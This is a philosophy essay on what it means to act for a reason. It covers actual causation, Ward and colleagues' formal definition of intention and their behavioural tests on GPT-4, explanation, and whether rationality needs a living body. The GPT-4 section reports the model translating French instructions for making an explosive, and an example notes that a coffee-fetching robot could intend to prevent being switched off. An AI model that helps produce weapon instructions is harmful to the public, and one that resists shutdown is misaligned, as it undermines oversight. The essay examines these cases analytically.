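The simple test, which lawyers call the but-for test, can also rule out real reasons. Suppose the courier's tank is low and she has heard that the short road is closed. She considers both facts and turns off. If she had believed the tank was full, she would still have turned off because of the closure, and if she had believed the road was open, she would still have turned off for fuel. The test therefore implies that neither fact was a reason she turned off, although both were.

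Theories of actual causation, which are about what caused a particular event, were partly a response to cases like this. As Harding and colleagues describe the general approach, one thing causes another if it passes the but-for test when we hold certain other variables fixed, possibly at values they did not actually have. The courier's belief about the tank makes the difference between turning and not turning if we hold fixed that she believes the road is open, and her belief about the road does if we hold fixed that she believes the tank is full.

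But if we can hold the other variables at any values we like, we count too many causes. Imagine a second courier who knows about the closure but isn't thinking about it. She sees that her fuel gauge is on empty and turns off. If her tank had been full, she would have remembered the closure at the junction and turned off because of it. The closure was not her reason, but it passes the test if we hold fixed that she believes her tank is full.

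Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a stricter definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. On this definition, one fact is an actual cause of another if:

1. Both facts obtained.
2. If the first had been different, and we hold some set of other variables at the values they *actually* had, the second would have been different.
3. No smaller part of the first fact meets these conditions by itself.

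The second courier did not think about the closure. If we hold that fixed and change her belief about the tank, she stays on the short road, so her belief about the tank is a cause of her turning. Her belief about the road is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference to whether she turns, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

The first courier thought about both the low tank and the closed road. Neither belief is a cause by itself, but the two together are, because she would have stayed on the short road if both had been different. The dispatcher should therefore say that she turned off for both reasons, and treat each as part of the cause. Most people would give this sensible answer without a theory.

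However, each courier would turn off if she believed that the tank was low or the road was closed, and not otherwise. To tell them apart, the dispatcher has to know whether the closure entered their thinking, and he can't learn that by varying these beliefs and watching whether they turn off.

### A formal definition of intention

Lawyers and computer scientists also want an account of acting for a reason. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not explain the "because". According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a leading textbook called the attempt at a formal definition "the road to hell", and computer scientists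 have not agreed on one.

Ward and colleagues try to explain the "because" with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so by this definition she intends to make them grow.

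The full definition uses a causal model of the world as the agent believes it to be. It also uses the idea of a *setting*, which is a complete list of the values of the background variables. An agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting e if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes everything in O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. The setting e belongs to the set for each variable in O.
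2. There is an alternative policy π̂ that the agent could have followed, such that

   E_π[Σ U] ≤ E_π̂[Σ U_{Y_{π|W}}]

3. The inequality would fail for any smaller set in place of Y or of any of the sets of settings.

The symbols in the inequality have these meanings:

- π is the agent's actual policy, a rule that fixes its decision given what it observes, and π̂ is the alternative.
- U is a utility variable, which measures something the agent values. Σ adds up all such variables.
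- E_π and E_π̂ are expected values, which average over all the settings according to their probabilities, if the agent follows π or π̂.
- W is the collection of the sets of settings from the first condition.
- Y_{π|W} means that, in the settings in W, we force each variable in Y to have the value it would have had under π. U_{Y_{π|W}} is the agent's utility when we do this.

The left-hand side is therefore what the agent expects from its actual policy, and the right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about anyway.

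In the main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 50, the loss of the garage at −30, and the loss of the car, which he would regret, at −5. The fire is then worth 50 − 30 − 5 = 15 to him. To find out what he intends, we ask what would make leaving the garage alone worth at least 15.

| What happens even without a fire | Value to Bob of not starting one | At least 15? |
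|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −5 | No |
| The insurance pays | 50 | Yes |
| Both | 45 | Yes, but the payment is enough by itself |

Bob intends to collect the insurance. He foresees destroying the car but does not intend it, because the only set in the table that includes the car and meets the second condition fails the third. Bratman's pilots differed in the same way. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses an older definition, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's "choice with commitment", which also allows agents to expect side effects without intending them. Ward and colleagues note that the law, by contrast, sometimes recognises an indirect intention to cause side effects that are almost certain, as when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it.

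The set Y can be larger than O because agents often act for several reasons. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6, so giving is worth 6 overall. Keeping the money would be worth 4 if she still got one of the benefits and 8 if she still got two, so she would give unless she could get at least two of them anyway. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three, though none would have persuaded her by itself. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because it adds nothing to any pair.

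The settings exclude outcomes that come about by luck. Suppose an algorithm that recommends videos scores a point whenever the user watches, and it shows him addictive videos to make sure that he does. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, and he then counts as watching whatever the algorithm shows. We can remove these settings from W without affecting the inequality, so the algorithm does not intentionally cause him to watch when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world, so an agent cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot affect.

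The agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to operate the machine, because it would skip either step if the result were certain anyway. If somebody might switch it off before it finishes, it can intend to prevent that too.

This is a good definition of what an ideal agent intends, but it does not capture Davidson's distinction. The man in his example wants to lose weight but goes to the gym only to keep a friend company. Suppose the weight loss and the company are worth 5 each to him and the effort subtracts 3, so going is worth 7. Staying at home would be worth 5 if he were certain to get one of these benefits anyway, and 10 if he were certain to get both, so the definition implies that he intends both. It does not allow for a benefit that he values but does not act on. Its defenders could reply that an ideal agent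 acts on everything it values, but then the definition does not apply to people like him.

The definition also relies on the idea of a decision without explaining what counts as one. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues explain that Louis did not intend this death, because he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle. But suppose he had recognised his uncle and lost control for that reason. He would have had the belief, but he still would not have killed his uncle intentionally because, like the climber, he never decided to do what he did.

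### Tests on GPT-4

We usually do not know a system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test that uses only its behaviour. They write Γ for a map that takes each version of a situation to the policy the system would follow in it. If M is the original situation, the system intends the outcomes in the smallest Y, with the smallest sets of settings, for which

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_{π|W}})

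In other words, the system does something different once those outcomes are certain. The two definitions agree when a system would choose the best policy in every version of the situation and would depart from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this account of intention as behavioural rather than mentalistic, but that is true only of the second definition, because the first depends on what the agent believes and wants.

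One example is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end, so the goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places went to the coin instead.

They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. These are early results from a handful of prompts, on a model that is now several generations old.

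| Prompt | GPT-4's reply | What they changed | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call for emergency help and do not self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| GPT-4's goal is to make the user say "banana", and the user asks about breakfast | A hint about a long, yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Agreement, with no more hints |
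| The same | The same | The user suggests an apple | Another hint about a yellow fruit |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | A hint about a fruit that monkeys like | The user says "monkey" | A hint towards "banana" |
| The user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | A translation | The user names the explosive and claims to know how to make it already | A refusal |

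The first four rows give sensible results. For example, they suggest that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple", and that it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana". The last row suggests that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. Perhaps GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user how to make it. Or perhaps it recognised this all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

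On either interpretation, the new sentence did more than make an outcome certain. Pearl's second step requires changing only one thing, which is hard to do by adding words to a prompt, since a model may respond to any of them. The same problem could affect the other rows, although their results look reasonable.

The test is also easy to pass. A few lines of code that print hints about yellow fruit until the word "banana" appears would give the same results in the second and third rows. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very wide range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. The tests therefore cannot establish that GPT-4 had goals, but they can help to show which goals it had if we have other grounds for thinking it had some.

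### How a fielder caught a ball twenty feet up

Even a true counterfactual about a deliberate action may concern something other than a reason. *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of Dray's 1957 book, begins with a baseball game on the radio. The announcer said that a long fly ball was about to hit high up on the centre-field fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not understand how he had done it. The spectators could have told them that he had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

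If there had been no ladder, the player would not have caught the ball. But the ladder was not his reason for catching it, and nobody had asked for his reason. If he had been playing lazily all season, someone might have asked why he made such an effort this time, and a good answer might have been that the club had threatened to cut his salary. He might not have caught the ball without the threat either. The but-for test does not distinguish the ladder from the threat, because an action usually depends on what makes it possible as well as on what makes it seem worth doing.

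Dray distinguishes explaining why something happened, which means showing that it had to happen given certain facts, from explaining how it could have happened, which means removing a reason for thinking that it couldn't. The listeners assumed that the fielder had nothing to stand on, and learning about the ladder corrects that assumption. The explanation can fully satisfy them even if they don't know his motives or whether fielders often use the platform.

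Historians often face the second kind of question. For example, how could the Privy Council have decided to dissolve the Short Parliament in 1640 when the powerful Earl of Strafford opposed this? One historian's answer is that Strafford arrived late to the meeting. This explains why he did not stop the others, but not why they wanted to dissolve Parliament.

The two kinds of question can have the same answer. Suppose the dispatcher asks how the courier could have taken the longer road when she was in such a hurry. It seems impossible to him that someone with her aims would do this. He may be satisfied to learn that she was low on fuel, which was also her reason. Dray allows for this by counting rational impossibility as well as physical impossibility. So whether someone wants a reason depends on what puzzles him, and we cannot always tell that from whether he asks "how" or "why".

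### Learning reasons from stories

Dray's historian removes the puzzle by telling a story that fills in the missing events. Hutto argues in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* that children first learn from stories how to explain actions by reasons. He thinks many psychologists are wrong about when children learn this because they rely on false-belief tests.

In the original test, children watch a puppet called Maxi see biscuits go into one of two cupboards. Maxi leaves, and an experimenter moves the biscuits to the other cupboard. The children then say where Maxi will think the biscuits are. To answer correctly, a child has to understand that Maxi's belief differs from her own, but not how that belief would combine with a desire for biscuits to give Maxi a reason to open the wrong cupboard. Hutto cites research in which five-year-olds failed to use simple knowledge of false beliefs to draw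 further conclusions about people's points of view.

On his view, children of this age have beliefs and desires but don't yet know how to combine them. They learn how from stories about people who act for reasons. For example, Little Red Riding Hood takes a basket of treats through the woods because she wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks the treats will help. At the house, she mistakes the wolf for her grandmother, and she runs away when she realises her mistake. Adults interrupt such stories to ask why a character did something, and correct the child's answers.

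The story also contains something close to a counterfactual. The girl walks up to the bed while she thinks it holds her grandmother and runs when she thinks it holds a wolf, so a child can see what difference the belief makes. Unlike a scientist's rules, stories show how a person's character and history affect what she does; a nervous girl, for example, might have run sooner.

The evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Hutto admits that he has no precise data on how many such stories children hear. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) reports that storytelling practices correlate with cultural differences in when children come to understand false beliefs, but do not seem to play the key role. It gives more importance to learning words for mental states. This is not a direct objection to Hutto's argument about reasons, since he assumes that children have a basic grasp of belief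 before they learn how beliefs and desires work together. To test that argument, psychologists would have to measure whether children who hear more of these stories get better at explaining *actions*.

A review of his later book, *Folk Psychological Narratives*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews separates this claim about how children learn from his further claim that explaining people by their reasons is itself a kind of storytelling. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, just as we may learn arithmetic by counting apples even though arithmetic is not about apples.

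### When a good story does not explain

If we learn about reasons from stories, we may be too ready to accept an explanation because it makes a good story. The novelist E. M. Forster thought that "the king died and then the queen died of grief" had a plot because it explains the queen's death. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, denies that a story needs a causal connection of this kind. In an example from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys, and a statue of Mitys later falls on the murderer and kills him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident. In Velleman's own version of Forster's story, the queen finds her husband's death funny and later dies by slipping on a banana skin.

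Velleman thinks these stories work because they arouse an emotion in the audience and then resolve it. The murder makes us indignant, and the statue's fall onto the murderer satisfies that indignation. He worries that we may mistake this sense of completion for an understanding of why things happened. The murder did not cause the statue to fall, and it would have killed the man even if he had been innocent.

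Counterfactuals can help us tell the difference. Velleman discusses a story from Herodotus about Psammenitus, an Egyptian king. The Persians captured him and made him watch as his daughter passed by as a servant and his son went to his execution. He showed no emotion at either, but broke down in grief when he saw an old servant among the prisoners. Montaigne thought the king was already so full of grief that the smallest addition made it overflow. The critic Walter Benjamin suggested other explanations, including that the king was unmoved by his family's fate because it was his own fate.

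Both explanations make a satisfying ending to the story, but they differ on what the king would have done if the servant had come first. If Montaigne was right, he would probably have stayed silent until his son or daughter passed, whereas if Benjamin's suggestion was right, he would have wept at once. We cannot repeat the procession, but if someone cannot say what their account implies about such cases, it is doubtful that they have given an explanation.

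Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, also distinguishes explanation from understanding. He starts from the view that one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second in a predictable way, but he denies that giving such an explanation is enough to understand what it explains. If he and Velleman are both right, a story can satisfy us without explaining anything, and we can have a correct explanation but still not feel that we understand.

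### Explaining a self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025, first released in 2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues tested which explanations people prefer. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, and then a child appears.

In the first part, 54 people in the United States watched seven animations each. The researchers told half of them that the blue car was self-driving and called it just a car for the rest. For each animation, the participants answered four requests:

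- **Description:** describe what the car did.
- **Purpose:** explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- **Mechanism:** explain how the situation influenced it to take them.
- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

In the second part, 382 other people rated the answers to the last three requests. Each saw one animation and 13 explanations of it, and rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was on five-point scales. The researchers averaged these ratings into a single measure of quality.

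Explanations by purpose and by mechanism both scored higher than counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. But 73% of the explanations contained at least two of the three types. The best predictor of an explanation's quality was how much raters thought it mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which request it answered.

In one scene, the car turned right and stopped to let pedestrians cross. Raters gave a score of 4.8 to the explanation that it was obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe, and 4.33 to the statement that it could have sped up at once if there had been no pedestrians.

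The raters preferred to hear the purpose, but that does not count against the view that explanations by reasons imply counterfactuals. If the car stopped to keep the pedestrians safe, it presumably would not have stopped on an empty road, and this is still true and relevant whichever explanation raters prefer. The researchers also asked for only one kind of counterfactual, in which the car acts differently because the situation has changed. They point out another kind, in which something bad happens because the car acts differently, such as "If it had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." This counterfactual also gives the purpose of stopping. The request for purposes was closer to this second kind, because it asked people to compare what the car did with its alternatives.

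Whether the writers thought they were explaining a self-driving car made no difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much they mentioned goals. This suggests that people explain such cars much as they explain human drivers. The result is weaker evidence about which explanations people like to *receive* for each, because the questions in the second part described the car as self-driving whichever version the writer had seen. It also doesn't show that people think these cars literally have desires, since, as the researchers note, we also say a car "doesn't want to start today".

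The study could not test whether the explanations were true. The researchers had designed the animations themselves, so there was no driver or driving program whose reasons the participants could get right or wrong. High ratings might reflect only the kind of satisfaction that worried Velleman.

In earlier experiments with a simpler system, which judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that people preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones. One might expect the opposite from the driving study. In related work, Greta Warren and colleagues found that people who received counterfactual explanations were more satisfied than people who received causal ones, but no better at predicting the system's decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by purpose would help people predict what a self-driving car will do next.

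## Whether rationality depends on a biological body

Participants in the driving study mentioned a car's goals just as much when they thought it drove itself. They may have been speaking loosely, but the good reasons account holds that something without a biological body could literally be rational. "Without a biological body" can mean three things:

- *Independence from tissue:* a rational agent need not be made of cells.
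- *Independence from life:* a rational agent need not be alive, or have needs that it must meet to go on existing.
- *Independence from a body:* a rational agent need not have any body or surroundings at all.

These examples separate them:

| | Made of cells | Alive, with needs | Has a body and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A silicon creature that feeds and repairs itself | No | Yes | Yes |
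| The delivery robot | No | No | Yes |
| A program that proves theorems and is connected to nothing | No | No | No |

If the silicon creature could act for reasons, rationality would not depend on biological tissue, but it might still depend on being alive. If a robot could act for reasons, rationality would not depend on tissue or life. The creature and the robot both have bodies and surroundings, so only an isolated program that acted for reasons could show that a rational agent needs neither.

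### The argument from content

The usual argument for independence from tissue has three premises:

1. When we explain an action by reasons, we cite the contents of the agent's attitudes and what those contents support. We do not cite the material that carries them.
2. We can explain by reasons anything whose states have such contents, support one another in the right way, and make the right difference to what it does.
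3. Something that is not biological can have such states.

The dispatcher, for example, explains the detour by mentioning a tank, a station and a parcel, but no nerve cells. This alone does not show that nerve cells are unnecessary, because a good explanation can leave out something essential. We can explain a fire by a dropped match and not mention the oxygen it also needed. The second and third premises are needed to rule out that rationality requires living tissue in the way that fire requires oxygen.

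The idea that reasons apply to rational beings of any kind is much older than computers. Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the command not to lie does not hold only for human beings. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* explains that, for Kant, we have a direct duty not to harm other rational beings, which on earth means other humans. He thought this might not be so everywhere, and once speculated about rational beings on another planet who could think only out loud. He also thought that a divine will would be rational without having any needs, so he accepted independence from life. But he would have resisted the third premise if it meant that a machine could be rational. He said that if our freedom consisted only in being moved by our own ideas, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, which keeps turning once someone has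 wound it up.

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam gave the argument its modern form while attacking the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. An octopus and a person can both be hungry, but their nervous systems are very different. If hunger were one particular physical and chemical state of the brain, they could not both have it. Putnam concluded that a state counts as hunger because of its role, which includes being caused by a lack of food and leading to a search for some. Different physical states can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

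It does not follow that *any* material will do, just as a clock can be made from brass or quartz but not from every material. The octopus example also does not extend to robots, because an octopus is alive. Putnam later gave up the view that a mental state is a state of a program, partly because two creatures could share a belief while running different programs. That change does not support the view that rationality needs biological tissue, since it makes belief depend even less on any particular inner workings.

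The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a similar view from engineering. Engineers can describe one computer as a set of circuits, as logic gates, or as a program that handles symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program, at which a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body. We predict the agent's behaviour by a single principle, which is that if it knows an action would achieve one of its goals, it will select that action.

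Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. On this definition, no structure inside the agent is its knowledge. A chess player can use indefinitely many facts about a position, such as whether the queen could take a pawn if the bishop moved. Newell thought that no finite structure could contain them all, so the player has to work them out as they become relevant. An observer can often predict the move anyway, as with Dennett's intentional stance.

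Newell treated the existence of a knowledge level as a fact about certain systems, rather than a way of describing any system. Not every program need have one, just as not every electronic circuit can be described as a set of logic gates. He also gave every agent a body, although it could be any physical system with any way of interacting with its surroundings. His theory therefore supports the view that rationality can exist without biological tissue, and probably without life, but not without a body.

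In notes later added to *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) complains that both Newell and Dennett presume rationality. A designer can ask what a mechanism does without presuming that it is rational, and insects and microbes have many mechanisms that work well without being rational. This is a useful warning about the second premise. The valve in a toilet cistern has a function that brass and plastic can perform equally well, but it does not *believe* that the cistern is full, because a belief must also stand in rational relations to other states.

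### Boyle on rational animals

Matthew Boyle challenges the first premise, because he denies that we can separate an agent's reasons so neatly from the kind of creature she is. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), he criticises theories that first explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, and then add rational thought as a further capacity. On such a theory, the courier sees and wants things much as a dog does, but she also has a faculty that monitors these states and sometimes overrules them.

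Boyle finds two problems with this picture. If her desire for fuel is in itself just a push towards the station, her reason can only act on it from outside, as a rider controls a horse. It is then hard to see how she could want fuel *because* she sees the point of getting some. On this picture, she should also think of the animal whose desires she supervises as "it", but she thinks of it as "I". Boyle's own view belongs to a tradition that goes back at least to Aristotle. According to *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012), this tradition holds that rationality changes what perceiving and desiring are, rather than just adding another power to the human mind.

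*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, from Washington University in St. Louis, objects to such "transformative" theories. It argues that if non-rational animals do not perceive in precisely the sense that we do, then they do not perceive at all. A dog plainly sees the ball it is chasing, so we must share perception with it. Boyle's side could answer that seeing comes in two forms and that both are fully seeing, just as equilateral and non-equilateral triangles are both fully triangles.

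The argument from content can survive even if Boyle is right in this dispute. If adding a reasoning module to a creature that merely perceives and wants could not produce a rational agent, that would be true whether the creature was made of cells or silicon. Boyle's criticism concerns how an agent's capacities fit together and implies nothing about their material. Kant, a leading figure in the transformative tradition, accepted that there could be rational beings who were not human.

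### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) contains the best-known objection to the second premise. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. With a good enough rule book, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand Chinese. A computer running the rules as a program would do no more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

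Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Bishop (2020) quotes this definition in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* and agrees with Searle. Bishop thinks that machines make mistakes because computation cannot understand anything.

Searle does not acquire beliefs about filling stations by handling the slips of paper in the room, even though the slips seem to stand in all the right relations. The answer to a question about a closed filling station is to try another one, and the answer would have been different if the question had been about an open one. But the characters are about filling stations only because Chinese speakers use them that way.

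In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss the standard reply to Searle. Searle plays the part of the computer's processor, and Haugeland points out that nobody ever suggested the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that a whole system, including the rules and a large store of facts, would understand it. Searle had already answered that if he memorised the rules and the facts and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

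But suppose we ask this man, in English, whether Paris is in France, and he says yes. We then ask him in Chinese, and the rules he has memorised lead him to write that it is not. He would not know that he had contradicted himself. To make sense of his behaviour, we would have to attribute one set of beliefs to the man who speaks English and another to whatever is answering in Chinese. The man is unaware of the second set, but that does not show whether it exists, so the thought experiment leaves the matter open.

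The complaint that a computing system's meanings are borrowed is harder to answer. Haugeland calls meaning *derivative* if something else confers it, as we confer meaning on a map, and *original* if nothing does. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes the complaint against language models, on the grounds that their words are defined only by their relations to other words. One reply is to connect the system to the world. If the room has cameras and wheels, its use of the word for "station" can depend on detecting actual stations and can help it travel to them. Searle objected that the cameras would only send him more symbols, but he was again looking for understanding in the processor rather than in the whole system.

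In another reply, Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after the capsule holding his frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. If we say that its goals are really its owner's, then our own goals are borrowed in the same way, because natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes. One can object that the owner has intentions for the robot to borrow, whereas genes have none. But the robot will meet situations that its owner never imagined. If it moves the capsule because it detects a flood, we cannot explain this by the owner's beliefs, since he is frozen and knows nothing about the flood.

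Searle thought that a mind needs the causal powers of a brain, but he did not claim that only living tissue could have them. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could, just as it is an empirical question whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. His objection is therefore to the claim that a program is enough for a mind, and the argument from content does not depend on that claim.

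### Following a rule and merely fitting it

Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, asks what it takes for a rule to guide behaviour rather than just describe it. A stone falling from a cliff fits the formula *s* = ½*gt*², but it does not work out how far to fall. When Searle drives in Britain, the rule "drive on the left" is part of what causes him to do so, and it sets a standard that he can fail to meet.

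Searle adds that two rules can fit the same behaviour when only one of them guides it. In a British car, he would drive the same way whether he followed the rule "drive on the left" or the rule "keep the steering wheel next to the centre line". He takes this to show that a rule's content matters, not just the behaviour it predicts. He is right, but a defender of the second premise can agree, because the two rules would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. If Searle drove a French car in Britain, with the wheel on the left, the first rule would keep him on the left of the road and the steering wheel rule would send him into oncoming traffic.

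Searle also requires that a person could become conscious of the rule, and that there be a "gap" between her reasons and her action. Her beliefs and desires do not force her to act, and she still has to go ahead and do it. Newell found something like this gap in his own theory. He recalls a story in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he will have to marry. Newell says that even if we knew everything the princess knows and wants, we might be unable to predict her signal, though a complete description of the lower levels could still determine it. If he is right, a machine's reasons can also leave its action open, even though its program and circuits determine what it does next. Searle would reply that the gap in people is real and not just a limit on one kind of description. To use that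 against machines, though, he would have to show that our neurons leave a gap too.

### Whether a rational agent has to care

Haugeland rejected the Chinese room argument, but he was just as confident that computers lack original meaning. His own objection was to the third premise. He argued that for a thought to be about something, there must be a difference between getting that thing right and getting it wrong. In science, this difference exists because scientists do experiments whose results could conflict with their theories, and they try to resolve any conflicts that appear. Someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Sometimes scientists also have to accept that the whole theory may have to be abandoned, which takes a deeper kind of responsibility.

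Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* summarise Haugeland's related idea of existential holism, according to which computers have no sense of self, so nothing that happens to them can enlarge or diminish it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his demand for caring to language models and treats it as a criticism of additive theories, which brings him close to Boyle. On this view, nothing can understand language without caring, so we could not add caring to a system that already understood language.

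One of Haugeland's arguments is that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considers the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a rule of higher priority, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". But his argument compares different levels, a whole person and a computer's processor. The courier can refuse to deliver a parcel even though her neurons must obey the laws of chemistry. Similarly, a processor that must execute every instruction could be part of a system that turns down requests. The processor's behaviour can't settle whether such a system would really be taking responsibility.

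Haugeland's more basic point about risk is strong, because a system that never treated a conflict between its beliefs as a problem would hardly have beliefs. This was also part of Cherniak's minimal standard of rationality. But we can describe caring about such a conflict without mentioning cells. A scientist who cares looks for the source of the conflict, gives up other things to find it, and changes her mind when she does. If a machine did all this reliably, in new situations and even when doing so set back its other goals, Haugeland would need to say what was still missing.

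He might say that nothing was at stake for the machine. Enactivists have a theory that would explain why. They hold that a mind is the activity of a living body in its surroundings. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so things can be good or bad *for it*. Suppose the dispatcher leaves his delivery robot in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery. It will work as before once he charges it, whereas the courier would die if she went without food for that long. Low charge is a nuisance for the depot, but it is not obviously bad for the robot.

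This is the best argument that rationality depends on life, and it explains where many of our reasons come from. It is less convincing as an account of what a reason is. A hunger striker refuses food to get a prisoner released, and we understand her action even though it works against her survival. Enactivists can reply that only a living creature could have come to care about the prisoner. That may be true of every creature we know, but it is a claim about how agents acquire reasons, and it doesn't show that an agent with a different history could not have them.

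Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that rationality needs biological tissue, since the silicon creature can also die. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) tries to turn the enactive conditions into a design. It takes three of them from Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann: embodiment, participation in a shared activity, and precariousness, which means that the agent's continued existence is uncertain and matters to it. An artificial system qualifies only if it meets all three in one continuing history. For this purpose, a body is any particular organisation that persists, has its own state, and is limited in what it can do.

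By this standard, language-based agents without bodies take part in conversation but lack embodiment and precariousness. Computer models of simple self-maintaining organisms have these two features but do not use language. Someone could still doubt that anything mattered to a system with all three features, but not on the grounds that it had nothing to lose.

### Reasons that work only in some contexts

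Haugeland describes original meaning as distinctive of humans, so far as we know. If rationality required his kind of responsibility, no other animal would act for reasons. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, defends a less demanding standard. She thinks that an animal can have reasons of its own if it meets two conditions:

- It can combine the same goal with different means and the same means with different goals, depending on what it perceives.
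- It can make mistakes, so that there is a difference between choosing the wrong means to one goal and choosing the right means to another.

She does not require an animal to be conscious of its reasons or able to use them in every context. It can occupy what she calls "islands of practical rationality".

Experiments with rats show how uneven this flexibility can be. Rats press a lever less if pressing it stops producing food. But they keep going to the place where food usually arrives even if going there prevents the food from coming. So only pressing the lever looks like a means to an end. The pattern reverses when experimenters make the rats associate sugar with nausea. They immediately approach the sugar less, but they don't press the lever less until they have had the sugar again.

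Sarah Boysen's chimpanzee Sheba had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, so she got fewer. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had already taught Sheba to use. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller numeral more often than not, and so got more sweets. When Boysen brought back the real sweets, Sheba again pointed to the dish with more. Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she could not use when looking at the sweets.

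Perhaps Sheba had this reason all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at food. Boysen tested five chimpanzees with a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other. If temptation were the whole problem, this should have been very hard, because only one dish held anything tempting. Three did as well as they had with two numerals, which favours Hurley's suggestion. The other two did no better than chance. One preferred the sweets whatever their number and the other preferred the numerals, so perhaps neither explanation fits every animal. Hurley's argument does not depend on the result, because she needs only the possibility that an animal's reasons are tied to a context.

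Human reasoning is uneven too, as the card puzzle showed, though people can usually apply a reason from one subject to another. Rationality therefore varies in how flexibly an agent combines means and ends, in how many contexts it can do so, and in whether it can state and generalise its reasons. A creature may do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, so asking simply whether it is rational can be misleading.

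Hurley thinks that different architectures can support rationality, and that we could still be rational even if our own neural networks turned out to be an unreadable tangle. But she does not count every system that pursues a target as rational. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees leaves the room at 15, nothing in the thermostat itself makes this a failure to reach 20 rather than a success in reaching 15. An animal's behaviour is more complex, and evolution has given the animal functions, so there is something it is *supposed* to do. Hurley is inclined to think that complex behaviour and evolved functions are together enough to make mistakes possible, though she admits she has no knockdown argument.

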